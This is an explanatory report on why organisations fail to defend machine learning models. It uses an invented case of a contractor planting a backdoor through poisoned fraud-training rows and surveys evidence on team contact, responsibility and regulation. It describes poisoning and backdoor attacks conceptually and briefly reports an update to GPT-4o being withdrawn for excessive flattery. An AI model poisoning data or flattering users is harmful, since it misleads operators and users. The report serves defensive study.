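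These results fit the view that organisations add defences when they feel threatened and know what to do. They fit less well with isolation as the main cause, which might leave larger organisations with fewer defences because they usually have more separate teams. But they also have more money and staff, which could offset the effect of isolation. The survey had no questions about communication between teams, so it can't show whether contact matters more or less than the factors in the table.

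The direction of cause is also uncertain. An organisation might add defences after an attack, or it might notice an attack only because it already had logs and people who read them. Grosse and colleagues similarly note that knowing about attacks may make people worry more, or worry may lead people to learn about attacks. The p-values do not measure how large the links are. Some of the seven measures, such as documentation, do little against an attack on a model unless someone uses them for that purpose.

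Only 17.2% of the participants rated the chance of an attack in the next 12 months as high or very high, while 49.6% rated it as low or very low. Their caution about spending money on defences may have been reasonable. About 17% had seen someone get around an AI system, but only five people described what the researchers counted as an attack on a model. Three of these cases were evasion, and in two of those the participants doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. Many participants who dismissed poisoning said that outsiders had no access to their training data, which, if true, is a good reason to dismiss it.

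A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence of safety, though. None of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks. A team that doesn't monitor its models will rarely see an attack, so it has little reason to start monitoring. Contact with other teams could give it a reason. At the bank in the earlier example, the fraud investigators would know about thefts that the model had missed, and the model team could find out whether those thefts had anything in common.

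The survey dates from 2022, and its participants did not represent all practitioners. The researchers recruited some of them from an online community for users of a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Up to 35 participants were academics without industry experience. Including these two groups could have raised the share of participants who knew about AML, which was 28.7%.

### Does a background in security help?

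If ignorance is the main problem, people with security training should be more alert to attacks on models. The small survey by Kakkad and colleagues seemed to show that they were, but it contains a calculation error.

The appendix shows that each reported p-value, 0.017 for security experience and 0.035 for security education, is only the probability of the researchers' exact table of answers. A p-value must also include every other table that is no more likely. For education, there are 792 ways to divide the 12 answers between the seven people who had studied security and the five who had not. The researchers' table accounts for 28 of these, which gives 0.035. Adding the equally or less likely tables brings the total to 57, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. The same correction gives about 0.80 for work experience. Neither result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

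Unexpectedly, three of the five people without security education called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with only one of the seven who had it. Most of those seven chose "moderately relevant". The survey therefore provides no evidence that security training raises concern, but it is too small to rule that out.

The larger survey by Grosse and colleagues offers somewhat better evidence. The 15 participants from IT security companies considered backdoors (p = 0.002), evasion (p = 0.02) and inference about training data (p = 0.026) more relevant than other participants did, but the groups did not differ significantly on the other attacks. General knowledge of machine learning was associated with greater concern only about evasion and inference, whereas knowledge of AML was associated with greater concern about every real attack in the survey. A short course on these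 attacks might therefore do more than hiring someone with a general background in either field, but the survey could not test this because no participant received such a course.

### How the causes work together

Asking for a single main cause can be misleading, because some defences need several things at once. To catch the contractor's backdoor in the invented bank example, someone had to know that such attacks exist, and someone had to find out from the data team who could add rows to the training table. Let k be the share of organisations with the necessary knowledge and c the share with the necessary contact. If the two are unrelated and nothing else stands in the way, the share that can catch the backdoor is

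share protected = k × c.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of organisations have the knowledge (k) and 30% have the contact (c), so that 6% are protected. Giving every organisation the contact would raise this to 20%, and giving every organisation the knowledge would raise it to 30%. Protecting all of them would require both. In this simple model, it is always better to improve the scarcer of the two first. Kumar and colleagues found working knowledge in 18% of their organisations. Nobody has a comparable figure for contact, which is one reason the ranking of the two causes remains uncertain.

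Contact also spreads knowledge, which the model leaves out. Suppose that each of four teams independently has a 10% chance of including someone who understands backdoors. If the teams are isolated, the team that needs this knowledge has it 10% of the time. If they talk to one another, it can draw on all four, and the chance rises to 34% (1 − 0.9^4). If the chance per team is only 1%, contact raises the chance to just under 4%, which is still small. This fits the idea that training has to come first in organisations where almost nobody knows about the attacks, and that contact becomes more valuable as knowledge spreads.

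Even an organisation with both might go without a defence, because deadlines, cost and the loss of accuracy that Mink and colleagues describe would remain.

### Who knew what in known incidents?

Real incidents could show whether one team had information that another needed, but companies rarely publish such details. Commentators often add an organisational explanation afterwards.

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. According to Kakkad and colleagues, Tay learned from its conversations with users, and within 24 hours it was posting aggressive messages because users had sent it such messages. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised publicly, saying that a group of people had exploited a weakness in a coordinated attack. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse and tested Tay with different groups of users, but had overlooked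 this kind of attack.

The recorded cause is therefore an oversight in planning. Microsoft did not say whether anyone in the company had foreseen the attack or whether security specialists had examined the design, so citing Tay as a failure of communication between teams goes beyond the public record. The case did affect how other companies saw the threat. Ten of the organisations in the study by Kumar and colleagues named poisoning as the attack that would harm them most. The researchers suggest Tay as a possible reason, and one financial technology company mentioned it.

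A second Microsoft case is better documented. In 2023 the cloud security company Wiz reported that Microsoft AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data. The researchers had shared models and training data through a link on a public web page. The link gave access to an entire storage account, including backups of two employees' computers, and let visitors change files as well as read them. Anyone who found it could have tampered with models that other people would download, although there was no report that anyone had.

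According to Microsoft, one of its automated scans had found the link, but the company wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm. Microsoft did not say whether anybody had asked the researchers about the link before dismissing the warning. Wiz sensibly advised security teams to work closely with data science and research teams, but it had no inside view of how the teams worked together, so its advice is not evidence that poor contact caused the exposure. The exposure also resulted from a mistake in ordinary access control, which could have been prevented without any knowledge of AML.

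The clearest recent record comes from a case without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later explained that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway because its standard tests and trials with users looked good, and it had no specific test for flattery. More contact between the testers and the people who made the decision would probably not have helped on its own, but a test that measured what the testers had noticed might have.

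One participant in the survey by Grosse and colleagues described an incident much like the invented case of the contractor. Employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt that automation threatened their jobs, and they delayed or sabotaged the work, which made the models worse. The people who saw the labellers' resentment may not have been those who trained the models. If so, contact between the two groups could have mattered a great deal. But the account is a single anonymous sentence, and it omits who noticed the sabotage, when, and whom they told.

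### Organisation and failures in ordinary software

Research on ordinary software has compared measures of organisation with measures of failure, which the studies of machine learning have not done. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) examined whether the way people were organised to build a binary (a compiled program file) could predict whether it would fail in the first six months after release. The study covered 3,404 binaries in Microsoft's Windows Vista, built from more than 50 million lines of code.

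They used eight measures taken from editing records and the company's reporting lines. These included how many engineers had edited a binary, how many of those engineers had since left, and how many parts of the organisation had each made more than a tenth of the edits. Another measure was how far down the hierarchy they could find a manager whose staff had made at least three quarters of the edits. They expected a binary to be more reliable when its ownership was concentrated in one small group.

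The researchers then compared these measures with five established ways of predicting failure. Precision and recall have the same meaning as for the fraud model, but apply to failure-prone binaries instead of frauds.

| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
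| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational measures ranked first on both counts. They also worked on binaries that the researchers had not used to build the prediction. Across 50 random splits of the data, with two thirds for building and one third for testing, precision averaged 87% and recall 84%.

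This shows that organisational structure helps predict software quality, but not that it causes failures. A difficult or central component may attract engineers from many departments and also fail more often because it is difficult. Moving the work to one team might then change little. One of the eight organisational measures was the number of edits, which Nagappan and colleagues also used to measure change to the code, so part of the predictive success does not come from reporting lines. They also did not measure communication, so their results do not show whether engineers in distant departments talked less than those in the same group.

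The result is also difficult to apply to security. In a 2015 study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan compared 374,686 ordinary bugs with 703 vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. They found only a weak link between the two, and the files with the most bugs relative to their size were not those with the most vulnerabilities by the same measure. An organisation that reduces ordinary failures may therefore not reduce successful attacks to the same extent.

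### More people, more vulnerabilities

Other research has examined vulnerabilities directly. Meneely (2011), in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, a thesis that includes his work with Laurie Williams, set two common beliefs against each other. According to one, many developers looking at the same code will find its faults. According to the other, too many developers lose track of what the others are doing and create faults. Meneely counted how many people had changed each file in three open-source projects before a release, and checked which files later needed a security repair:

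| Project | Files studied | Vulnerable files | Average developers per vulnerable file | Average developers per other file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 10,454 | 284 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| PHP | 776 | 44 | 6 | 1 |
| Wireshark | 2,541 | 67 | 6 | 3 |

In the Linux kernel, 44.4% of the files that nine or more developers had changed were vulnerable, compared with under 3% of the rest. However, only 9.5% of all the vulnerable files were in this group, so a security team that checked only it would have missed the other 90.5%.

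One of Meneely's results gives some support to isolation as a cause. He drew a network that linked two developers if they had changed the same file within a month, and looked for files that connected otherwise separate groups. In all three projects, these files were more likely to be vulnerable. In the Linux kernel, about 20% of the files that scored highest on this measure were vulnerable. But a file that many people edit is also more likely to connect separate groups, and he did not compare files with equal numbers of developers. The number of developers may therefore explain the whole result, whether or not the groups were separate.

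Meneely also checked whether his network reflected real contact by surveying developers from the same projects. Among the 124 who replied, those who had changed the same file in the same month usually regarded each other as collaborators. This strengthens the evidence that more collaboration does not automatically improve security, because his main finding was that the files with the most collaborators were the most likely to be vulnerable.

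The extra developers may still not have caused the vulnerabilities. Important files attract more developers, but also more attackers and security researchers, who find more of their flaws. A large file has more places for both edits and mistakes. All three projects used the programming language C, and Meneely could count only vulnerabilities discovered by early 2010.

*An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Tejeda and colleagues, 2014) later dealt with one of these objections. It analysed 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, in which developers check one another's changes, and 667 vulnerabilities that the reviews had missed. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews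 that fixed vulnerabilities. The researchers name a lack of security experience and of familiarity among collaborators as risk factors.

Project leaders may have assigned more reviewers to changes that already looked risky, so this result does not prove that extra reviewers do harm. It does suggest that reviewers' knowledge matters more than their number. Experience with the code may also matter. In a 2013 study of the Apache web server, Meneely and other colleagues found that a change was twice as likely to introduce a vulnerability when its author was new to that code.

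These findings are a reason not to invite every machine learning pipeline team to every decision. If ten people approve a training table and each assumes that another has checked where the rows came from, the table is no safer than if one person had approved it. The data team's knowledge of the labellers would help a model team worried about poisoning, but a deployment engineer who has never seen the table and doesn't know what a backdoor is would add little.

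### A study that could separate communication from knowledge

To find out how much isolation matters, researchers would have to change the contact between teams and leave everything else alone. They could recruit companies that train their own models and assign each at random to one of four groups:

| | No course on attacks | Course on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **No added contact** | Group A | Group B |
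| **Regular contact between teams** | Group C | Group D |

In groups C and D, the data, model, deployment and security teams would meet for half an hour a week to discuss what they had changed and what had looked odd. In groups A and B, each team would spend the same half hour meeting on its own, so that extra time to think about the model would not explain any difference between the groups. The teams in groups B and D would all take a course covering the same attacks, but each team would take it separately so that the course did not bring them together. The researchers would record who talked to whom before and during the study, because some teams in groups A and B might already be in close contact and some in groups C and D might skip the meetings.

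With senior managers' agreement, the researchers could plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of each company's training data and see whether the teams found it within a month. Counting the defences that teams say they have would not be enough, because people in the trained groups would know which answers sounded good. The backdoor should resemble the contractor's, with a clue in each team's part of the pipeline but no clue that would reveal it alone. The people judging whether a team had found it should not know which group the company was in.

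Comparing group C with group A would show how much contact helps groups that lack special knowledge, and comparing D with B would show how much it helps groups that have it. If isolation is the main obstacle, C should do much better than A. If ignorance is the main obstacle, B should do much better than A, and D only slightly better than B. If a defence needs both contact and knowledge, only D should do well.

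Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that 10% of the companies in group B find the backdoor, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% in group D at the usual 5% significance level. With p₁ = 0.1, p₂ = 0.3 and their average p = 0.2, the standard formula for the number of companies in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

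This gives 62 companies per group, or 248 in all, almost nine times as many organisations as Kumar and colleagues visited. Assigning pipelines within a few large companies to different groups would be cheaper, but employees in different groups would talk to one another, which would make the groups harder to compare.

A laboratory version would be more practical. Each group of three practitioners would receive the records of one poisoned fraud model. One person would get the training table, another the test results and the third the payment logs. Some groups could talk and others could only submit separate reports, and half the groups of each kind would take the short course first. With 62 groups in each of the four conditions, the experiment would need 744 people for perhaps an afternoon. It would measure how much talking helps people who have been told to look for a problem, but not whether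 busy teams would make time to talk at work.

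## Who should be responsible for defending the model?

Even teams that share all their information may leave a model undefended, because the team that could stop an attack most cheaply is not always the one that would suffer from it. Someone also needs the responsibility and budget to protect the whole model. Proposals range from volunteers in each team to national codes of practice. Most are based on argument or on experience with ordinary software, rather than on tests in machine learning teams.

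### Why talking may not be enough

In an invented example, a yearly check on new training data would cost the bank's data team 6 units of its budget. It would prevent an expected loss of 10 units, most of which would fall on other teams:

| | Data team | Model team | Deployment team | Whole bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Cost of the check | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
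| Net result | −4 | +3 | +5 | +4 |

The bank would gain 4 units from the check, but the data team would lose 4, so a data team that looks after its own budget will not run it. Explaining the danger to the data team doesn't change these figures, so its members may know exactly how a backdoor works and still decide to spend the money elsewhere.

Talking would help more if the teams could also trade. The deployment team could offer the data team 4.5 units towards the check, which would leave both half a unit better off, while the model team would gain 3 units without contributing. But teams in the same firm may have no way to pay one another, and the deployment team might hold out for a contribution from the model team. The deployment team would also struggle to confirm that the data team had checked properly, since a careful check and a careless one look the same until an attack happens.

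Real employees are less selfish than this. One software engineer interviewed by Mink and colleagues removed private information from a data set without being asked. Employees will probably do an afternoon's work out of goodwill more readily than a check that takes weeks and requires a manager to approve the time.

The simplest solution is to give the decision to someone responsible for the whole loss, such as the executive in charge of fraud prevention, who would spend 6 units to save 10. Putting the security team in the lead, as 53% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey did, solves the problem only if that team can also decide how the data team spends its time.

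### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The example is a case of free riding, in which people benefit from work that they leave to others. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a book chapter from 2004, analyses free riding among people who keep a computer system reliable. Each person i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and receives a value vᵢ if the system works. The expected payoff is

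P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ,

where P is the probability that the system works and F is the combined effort. Varian considers three ways in which efforts can combine, and illustrates them with the walls of a city:

- **Total effort:** F is the sum of the efforts, as when builders all strengthen the same wall.
- **Weakest link:** F is the smallest effort, because attackers climb the wall at its lowest point.
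- **Best shot:** F is the largest effort, because the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

As an invented example, suppose that P = 1 − e^(−F), so a system without any protection always fails. The data team has v = 2 and c = 1, while the deployment team has v = 5 and c = 2. The deployment team has more to lose, but the data team can do the work at half the cost.

| | Chance that the system works if each team decides alone | Chance if a manager decides for both |
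|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 60% | 86% |
| Weakest link | 50% at best | 57% |
| Best shot | 50% or 60% | 86% |

When protection depends on the teams' total effort, the deployment team does all the work because it gets more value per unit of cost (5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, against 2 ÷ 1 = 2 for the data team). A manager would instead assign the work to the data team, whose costs are lower, and ask for more of it. Free riding can therefore result in too little protection, provided by the wrong team.

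In the weakest-link case, neither team has a reason to do more than the other. The team with less to gain relative to the effort required sets the level, and both teams can get stuck doing nothing. Varian expects the best-shot case to turn out like the total-effort case. With these numbers, however, the data team might do the work to its own lower standard, and the deployment team would then gain too little from building a better check from scratch to justify the effort.

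A real pipeline mixes these cases. Detecting the contractor's backdoor is close to a best-shot case, since one good check by any team could expose it. Controlling who can edit the training data is closer to a weakest-link case, because an attacker will look for the least protected source.

Varian also considers what happens when people act in turn, as teams in a pipeline do. In the total-effort case, the data team goes first and does nothing, and the deployment team then does enough for a 60% chance of success. But if the deployment team committed first, by announcing that it had no budget for checks, the data team would do a little work and the chance would fall to 50%. So a team can make a model less safe by telling another team its plans.

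A firm could change these incentives by charging for losses. When security depends on total effort, Varian recommends that whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply should pay a fine equal to everyone else's losses. In the bank example, the data team would face an expected fine of 8 units on top of its own loss of 2, so it would choose to spend 6 on the check. The fine should not go to the other teams as compensation, because they might then stop taking care.

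Fines of this kind don't work in general for a weakest link. Varian recommends a standard of due care instead, under which people pay for a failure only if their own effort fell below a set level. This rule also gives the right result for total effort, so a manager who isn't sure how the teams' efforts combine has a good reason to choose it. The manager still has to work out the right level and check that each team reaches it. Fines also give a data team that would have to pay for a poisoning attack a reason to keep quiet about suspicious rows.

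### Security champions and specialists

A security champion is a member of a development team who promotes security and stays in contact with the security team. Mink and colleagues recommend champions for machine learning teams. A firm can hire champions or offer training and recognition to employees who already care about security. It can then place these champions in particular projects or in the groups that review models.

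The evidence comes from ordinary software. Mink and colleagues cite studies in which champions made developers more aware of security, improved their contact with security staff and led them to adopt more protections. They also cite a survey in which app developers who involved a security expert released security updates more often. Fewer than a quarter of the developers surveyed had access to such an expert. The survey does not show that the experts caused the more frequent updates, because firms that care about security may be more likely both to hire experts and to update their apps.

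Champions take little staff time. If one person in each of the bank's four teams spent half a day a week as its champion, the total would be 0.4 of a full-time post. But a champion may lack the skill to build a defence and the authority to pay for one. A champion in the data team could explain that the deployment team stands to lose 5 units, but the check would still cost the data team 6 units.

For this reason, Mink and colleagues also recommend a dedicated machine learning security role, with someone to advise the teams and help them put defences in place. They accept that many organisations can't afford one. A cheaper option is for somebody in the security team to learn more about machine learning and take on simpler tasks, such as removing sensitive records from the training data. Whichever option a firm chooses, they advise stating clearly who is responsible for defending models against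 attacks.

Giving security to specialists may lead everyone else to stop caring about it. Mink and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing research in which developers who relied on security experts came to see security as the experts' problem. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, similarly argues that assigning several employees to a task any one of them could do may make a system less reliable, because each relies on the others. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 90% of poisoned batches. If two reviewers share the job and each relaxes enough to catch only 60%, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4²), even if their mistakes are independent.

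But people also pass on responsibility when there is no specialist, like the practitioners who left the job to IT staff or web developers. A specialist at least gives them someone competent to rely on. The danger seems smaller if each team keeps its own tasks and the specialist advises on them and inspects the results. Mink and colleagues stress that managers must assign security tasks explicitly, because employees will otherwise prioritize the tasks they were assigned.

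### Dividing the work by point of attack

Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, start from the places where an attacker could interfere with a model in use, and match each one with a defence and a job:

| Point of attack | Defence | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The input itself, such as a road sign | Cleaning the input before the model receives it | System and software developers |
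| Sensors and other devices | Testing for reliability | Staff who run the software or the model |
| The connection to the model | Network defence and encryption | Network and IT security |
| The computer that runs the model | Intrusion detection and access control | Network and IT security |
| The model's structure, for instance through a backdoor | Formal methods (mathematical proofs about a program) | Data or machine learning scientists |
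| Repeated queries that reveal how the model decides | Regular changes to the model | Data or machine learning scientists, with network staff |

This division gives existing security staff the parts they already understand. For example, attackers who control the connection to a model can replace its answers, so they don't need a subtle attack on the model. Gupta and Dasgupta also point out that a defence may require a particular team's access. Only the people who train a model can use adversarial training, whereas a system engineer can clean inputs while the model is running.

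The table doesn't cover the contractor at the bank, because Gupta and Dasgupta deliberately leave out poisoning. They consider only attacks on models already in use, and poisoning happens earlier. The table therefore makes nobody responsible for training data. The nearest entry is the backdoor in the model's structure, which is the scientists' responsibility. But the bank's scientists receive a finished table of transfers and can't tell who added which rows.

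Some of the assignments are also uncertain. Gupta and Dasgupta suggest in their discussion that attacks on sensors call for expertise in hardware or device security, but their table assigns this work to the staff who run the software. They offer the scheme as a starting point for debate and have no data from firms that tried it. In 2021, they thought attacks on models did not yet justify much spending beyond standard security, so their scheme mostly divides duties among a firm's existing staff.

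### The eight roles of SecMLOps

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, do include the training data. Their framework adds security to MLOps and divides the work among eight roles:

- A business stakeholder sets the security policy.
- A solution architect builds protection into the system's design.
- A data engineer prepares and protects the data.
- A data scientist trains the model.
- A software engineer writes secure code for the system.
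- A DevOps engineer automates releases and monitoring.
- An MLOps engineer coordinates the previous four and runs the pipeline.
- A SecMLOps engineer tests and monitors security, and leads the response to attacks.

The last two roles address isolation most directly, since one links the technical teams and the other follows security through every stage. The framework also requires two people to agree on important steps. In its worked example, a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars, both the data scientist and the SecMLOps engineer must approve each new version of the model. The data engineer and the SecMLOps engineer review any training data that differ too much from a reference set of verified records, which must be at least a tenth the size of the training data.

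The bank's reference set would contain 50,000 verified transfers. Reviewers might still miss the contractor's 300 rows, because those rows look like typical frauds. The reviewers would have to check where the rows came from, as well as whether they look unusual.

The framework's summary table also appears to contain a mistake. It assigns knowledge of secure data collection and data management to the data scientist, and knowledge of AML and robust training to the data engineer. The accompanying text reverses these, which makes more sense because the data scientist trains the model and the data engineer handles the data. A manager who relied on the table alone to plan training would choose the wrong courses for both roles.

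Zhang and colleagues tested their framework on the pedestrian detector, using 2,975 training images and 500 validation images from German cities. They measured the share of pedestrians that the detector missed, averaged over several rates of false alarm:

| Attack | Missed without defences | Missed with defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Altered images | 35.6% | 14.9% |
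| Both | 46.2% | 17.6% |

These results are for technical defences, not for the eight roles. The defended model used four training methods: mixing pieces of different images, stopping training early, adversarial training and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A single researcher could have applied all four. Early stopping and adversarial training sometimes did as well as all four combined, or better. The poisoning was also much cruder than the contractor's, since each label had a 10% chance of being wrong.

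The worked example describes how people in different roles would reach decisions. In one meeting, the data scientist shows that altered images can fool the detector, and the team decides to prioritize adversarial training. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare this arrangement with any other, so it is unknown whether a team with fewer roles would have made the same choice.

They concede that eight roles may overwhelm an organisation with little experience of MLOps or security, and that small teams may have to combine some of them. Combining roles weakens the separation of duties, which prevents people from approving their own changes. If the bank's data engineer also acted as its SecMLOps engineer, the same person would carry out both reviews of a suspicious batch of data.

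### Responsibility matrices

A firm can divide the work without creating new jobs. A responsibility matrix is a table that lists tasks in one direction and people or teams in the other, and states what each has to do. Project managers commonly allow only one party to answer for each task, although several may work on it. A matrix for the bank might look like this:

| Task | Data team | Model team | Deployment team | Security team |
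|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare new training rows with the payment logs | Does it and answers for it | Receives the result | Supplies the logs | Advises |
| Retrain the model without each data source in turn | Supplies the source of each row | Does it and answers for it | Receives the result | Advises |
| Look for customers who seem to be testing the fraud threshold | No part | Describes the likely pattern | Does it and answers for it | Receives the result |
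| Withdraw the model after a suspected attack | Advises | Advises | Does it | Answers for it |

Such a table reveals gaps before an attack occurs. For instance, if the deployment team refuses to supply the logs, the data team can't carry out its check, but it can show its manager the table. However, assigning the data team a task in the table doesn't give it the 6 units that the task requires. If the manager doesn't also give the team time to do the work, the assignment only determines who will be blamed if the work isn't done.

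The best recent evidence on matrices comes from *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for assessing AI systems. An outside assessor names the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. A matrix shows how far each role is involved at each stage, from deciding whether the system is worthwhile to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews these people about whether they did what their role required.

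The researchers tried the method on a company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Both organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Four of the 11 people interviewed had held more than one role, which made it hard to draw sharp boundaries between responsibilities. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and one interviewee found it difficult to answer questions about work from long ago. A matrix therefore needs a named person in each column and an update whenever that person leaves.

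The method revealed some problems. Future users of the document tool had so little say in its early planning that, according to its designer, the team was "building something that no one was asking for". Most of the six outside experts the researchers consulted thought the method was sound overall, but one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment. Kim and colleagues describe their results as exploratory and do not claim that the method improves a system. The trial shows that people can use such a matrix, but because the researchers did not study attacks, it does not show whether the matrix makes a model safer.

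### Does a compulsory security process help?

A firm can also require every project to complete security tasks. Microsoft did this for its ordinary software in 2004, when it made its Security Development Lifecycle compulsory. Developers had to attend security training, work out how someone might attack their product, check their code with automated tools and pass a final security review before release.

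Microsoft's own comparisons of products from before and after the change look impressive:

| Product | Period after release | Vulnerabilities before | Vulnerabilities after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows (XP, then Vista) | 1 year | 119 | 66 | 45% |
| SQL Server (2000, then 2005) | 3 years | 34 | 3 | 91% |

These figures do not prove that the process caused the improvement. The versions were released several years apart, and programming tools improved in that time. The number of known vulnerabilities also depends on how hard people look for them. Many companies kept Windows XP after Vista came out, so attackers and researchers may have had less reason to examine Vista in its first year. In January 2003 the Slammer computer worm spread worldwide through SQL Server 2000, which probably drew extra attention to that version. Microsoft also had no similar product from the same period,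 developed without the process, to use as a comparison.

Even if the process did cause most of the reduction, the figures don't show which of its parts worked, or whether it would help against attacks on models. The counts mostly cover programming errors, which a developer can find in the code and correct, whereas the contractor's backdoor involves no such error.

Mink and colleagues nevertheless recommend a similar process for machine learning, mainly for reasons to do with people. It would reserve time for security in projects that otherwise have none. Discussing possible attacks would teach developers to think like an attacker, and they might come to regard an insecure model as a bad one. Reserving time for security bears directly on the incentive problem, because if the bank's rules forbid releasing a model without a data check, the data team no longer has to decide whether the check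 is worth 6 units of its own budget.

### What governments and standards bodies require

A company can be in the same position as the bank's data team, because a successful attack may also harm its customers and other firms. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. It draws on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society. Some of the researchers work for firms that could profit from the recommendations, a conflict of interest that they disclose and independent reviewers examined. Governments can also assign duties to companies, much as a manager can assign them to teams.

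The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) does this for the whole supply chain. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators put it into use, and data custodians control the permissions for its data and the data's integrity. The code contains 13 principles, each with a note of who is mainly responsible for it. Some of the duties matter especially for attacks on models:

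| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Analyse threats such as data poisoning and manage the risks | Developers and system operators |
| Record where public training data came from and when | Developers |
| Control access to an API, for example by limiting queries | Developers |
| Test the model before release | Developers |
| Test the system before putting it into use | System operators, with support from developers |
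| Check and clean data | Developers, system operators and data custodians, as far as their access allows |

According to the law firm Ashurst, developers also have to supply security updates, while operators monitor how their systems behave. Some provisions deal directly with communication. If developers find a threat they can't remove, they have to tell the system operators, who have to tell the users. If the data custodian belongs to the developer's organisation, the developer has to include the custodian in discussions about what data the system needs.

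The code is voluntary, even where it uses the word "shall". In a public consultation, 80% of respondents supported the government's plan, and between 83% and 90% supported each principle. Those figures don't measure whether firms follow the code or suffer fewer attacks because of it.

The code assigns duties to organisations, and a bank that builds its own fraud model is developer, system operator and data custodian at once. The code therefore makes the bank responsible for nearly everything without settling which of its teams should do what. Three parties share the duty to check data, which could encourage free riding because each might rely on the other two.

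The code is also inconsistent about firms like this one. Under its definitions, a business that creates a model and puts it into use is both a developer and a system operator. But a later table of examples describes an organisation that creates an AI system for its own use as a developer only. A bank that read only that table might overlook the duty to test its system before putting it into use.

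The UK government intended the code to become the basis of an international standard, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has since produced one. ETSI first published a technical specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and announced the full European standard, EN 304 223, on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026). According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the full standard builds on the UK code and on earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies. ETSI describes it in *A world first* (2026) as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain. Minimum requirements resemble the standard of due care that Varian recommends, but a standard like this binds a company only if a law or a contract refers to it.

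The EU's AI Act is binding, but many of its security duties do not yet apply. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) equates the UK code's developers with the Act's "providers" and the code's system operators with the Act's "deployers". Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to protect them against threats such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system in use.

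These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to protect those models since August 2025.

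These dates matter little for the bank's fraud model, because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The bank's managers would therefore have to decide for themselves which team checks the training data, and find the 6 units to pay for it.

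## How can teams share what they know, and what should they not share?

Even after the bank has decided which team checks the training data, that team needs facts that other teams hold. The deployment team has the payment logs, the security team can look up who has permission to change a database, and the model team knows which fields affect the scores most. Teams can share these facts through written records, automatic checks, meetings, shared logs and exercises. Each method could have exposed the contractor's backdoor in some circumstances but not in others.

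### Handover records

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model, and a datasheet does the same for a data set. The standard model card has nine sections, on matters such as intended use and training data, and covers security only in passing. In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Cara Appel proposes a tenth section with five parts:

- a risk analysis, including how sensitive the data are, how many people have access to the model and what an attacker could gain;
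- the sources of the training and evaluation data, and any cleaning or adversarial training;
- protections in the model itself, such as an inspection for backdoors or a watermark;
- measures against extraction and inference, such as query limits;
- the security tests that the team has run, with their results.

She adds four questions to datasheets. Does the purpose of the data make an attack more likely? Has anyone taken measures against attacks while processing the data? Is there a list of known attacks on the data and of malicious access to it? Will there be security updates?

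A short record for the bank's fraud data might look like this. The entries on rows and permissions go beyond Appel's questions.

| Entry | Fraud training table, version 14 |
|---|---|
| Purpose and risk | Detecting fraudulent transfers; high risk, because a thief profits from every error |
| Rows by source | 499,700 from the payment system, 300 from the labelling contractor |
| Who may add rows | The payment system only |
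| Who sets the labels | Bank investigators for flagged transfers, the contractor for the rest |
| Fields a customer can choose | Amount, time, receiving account |
| Measures against tampering | Checks for format and duplicates; no comparison with the payment logs |
| Known attacks | None, but nobody has searched for any |
| Next security review | Before the next retraining |

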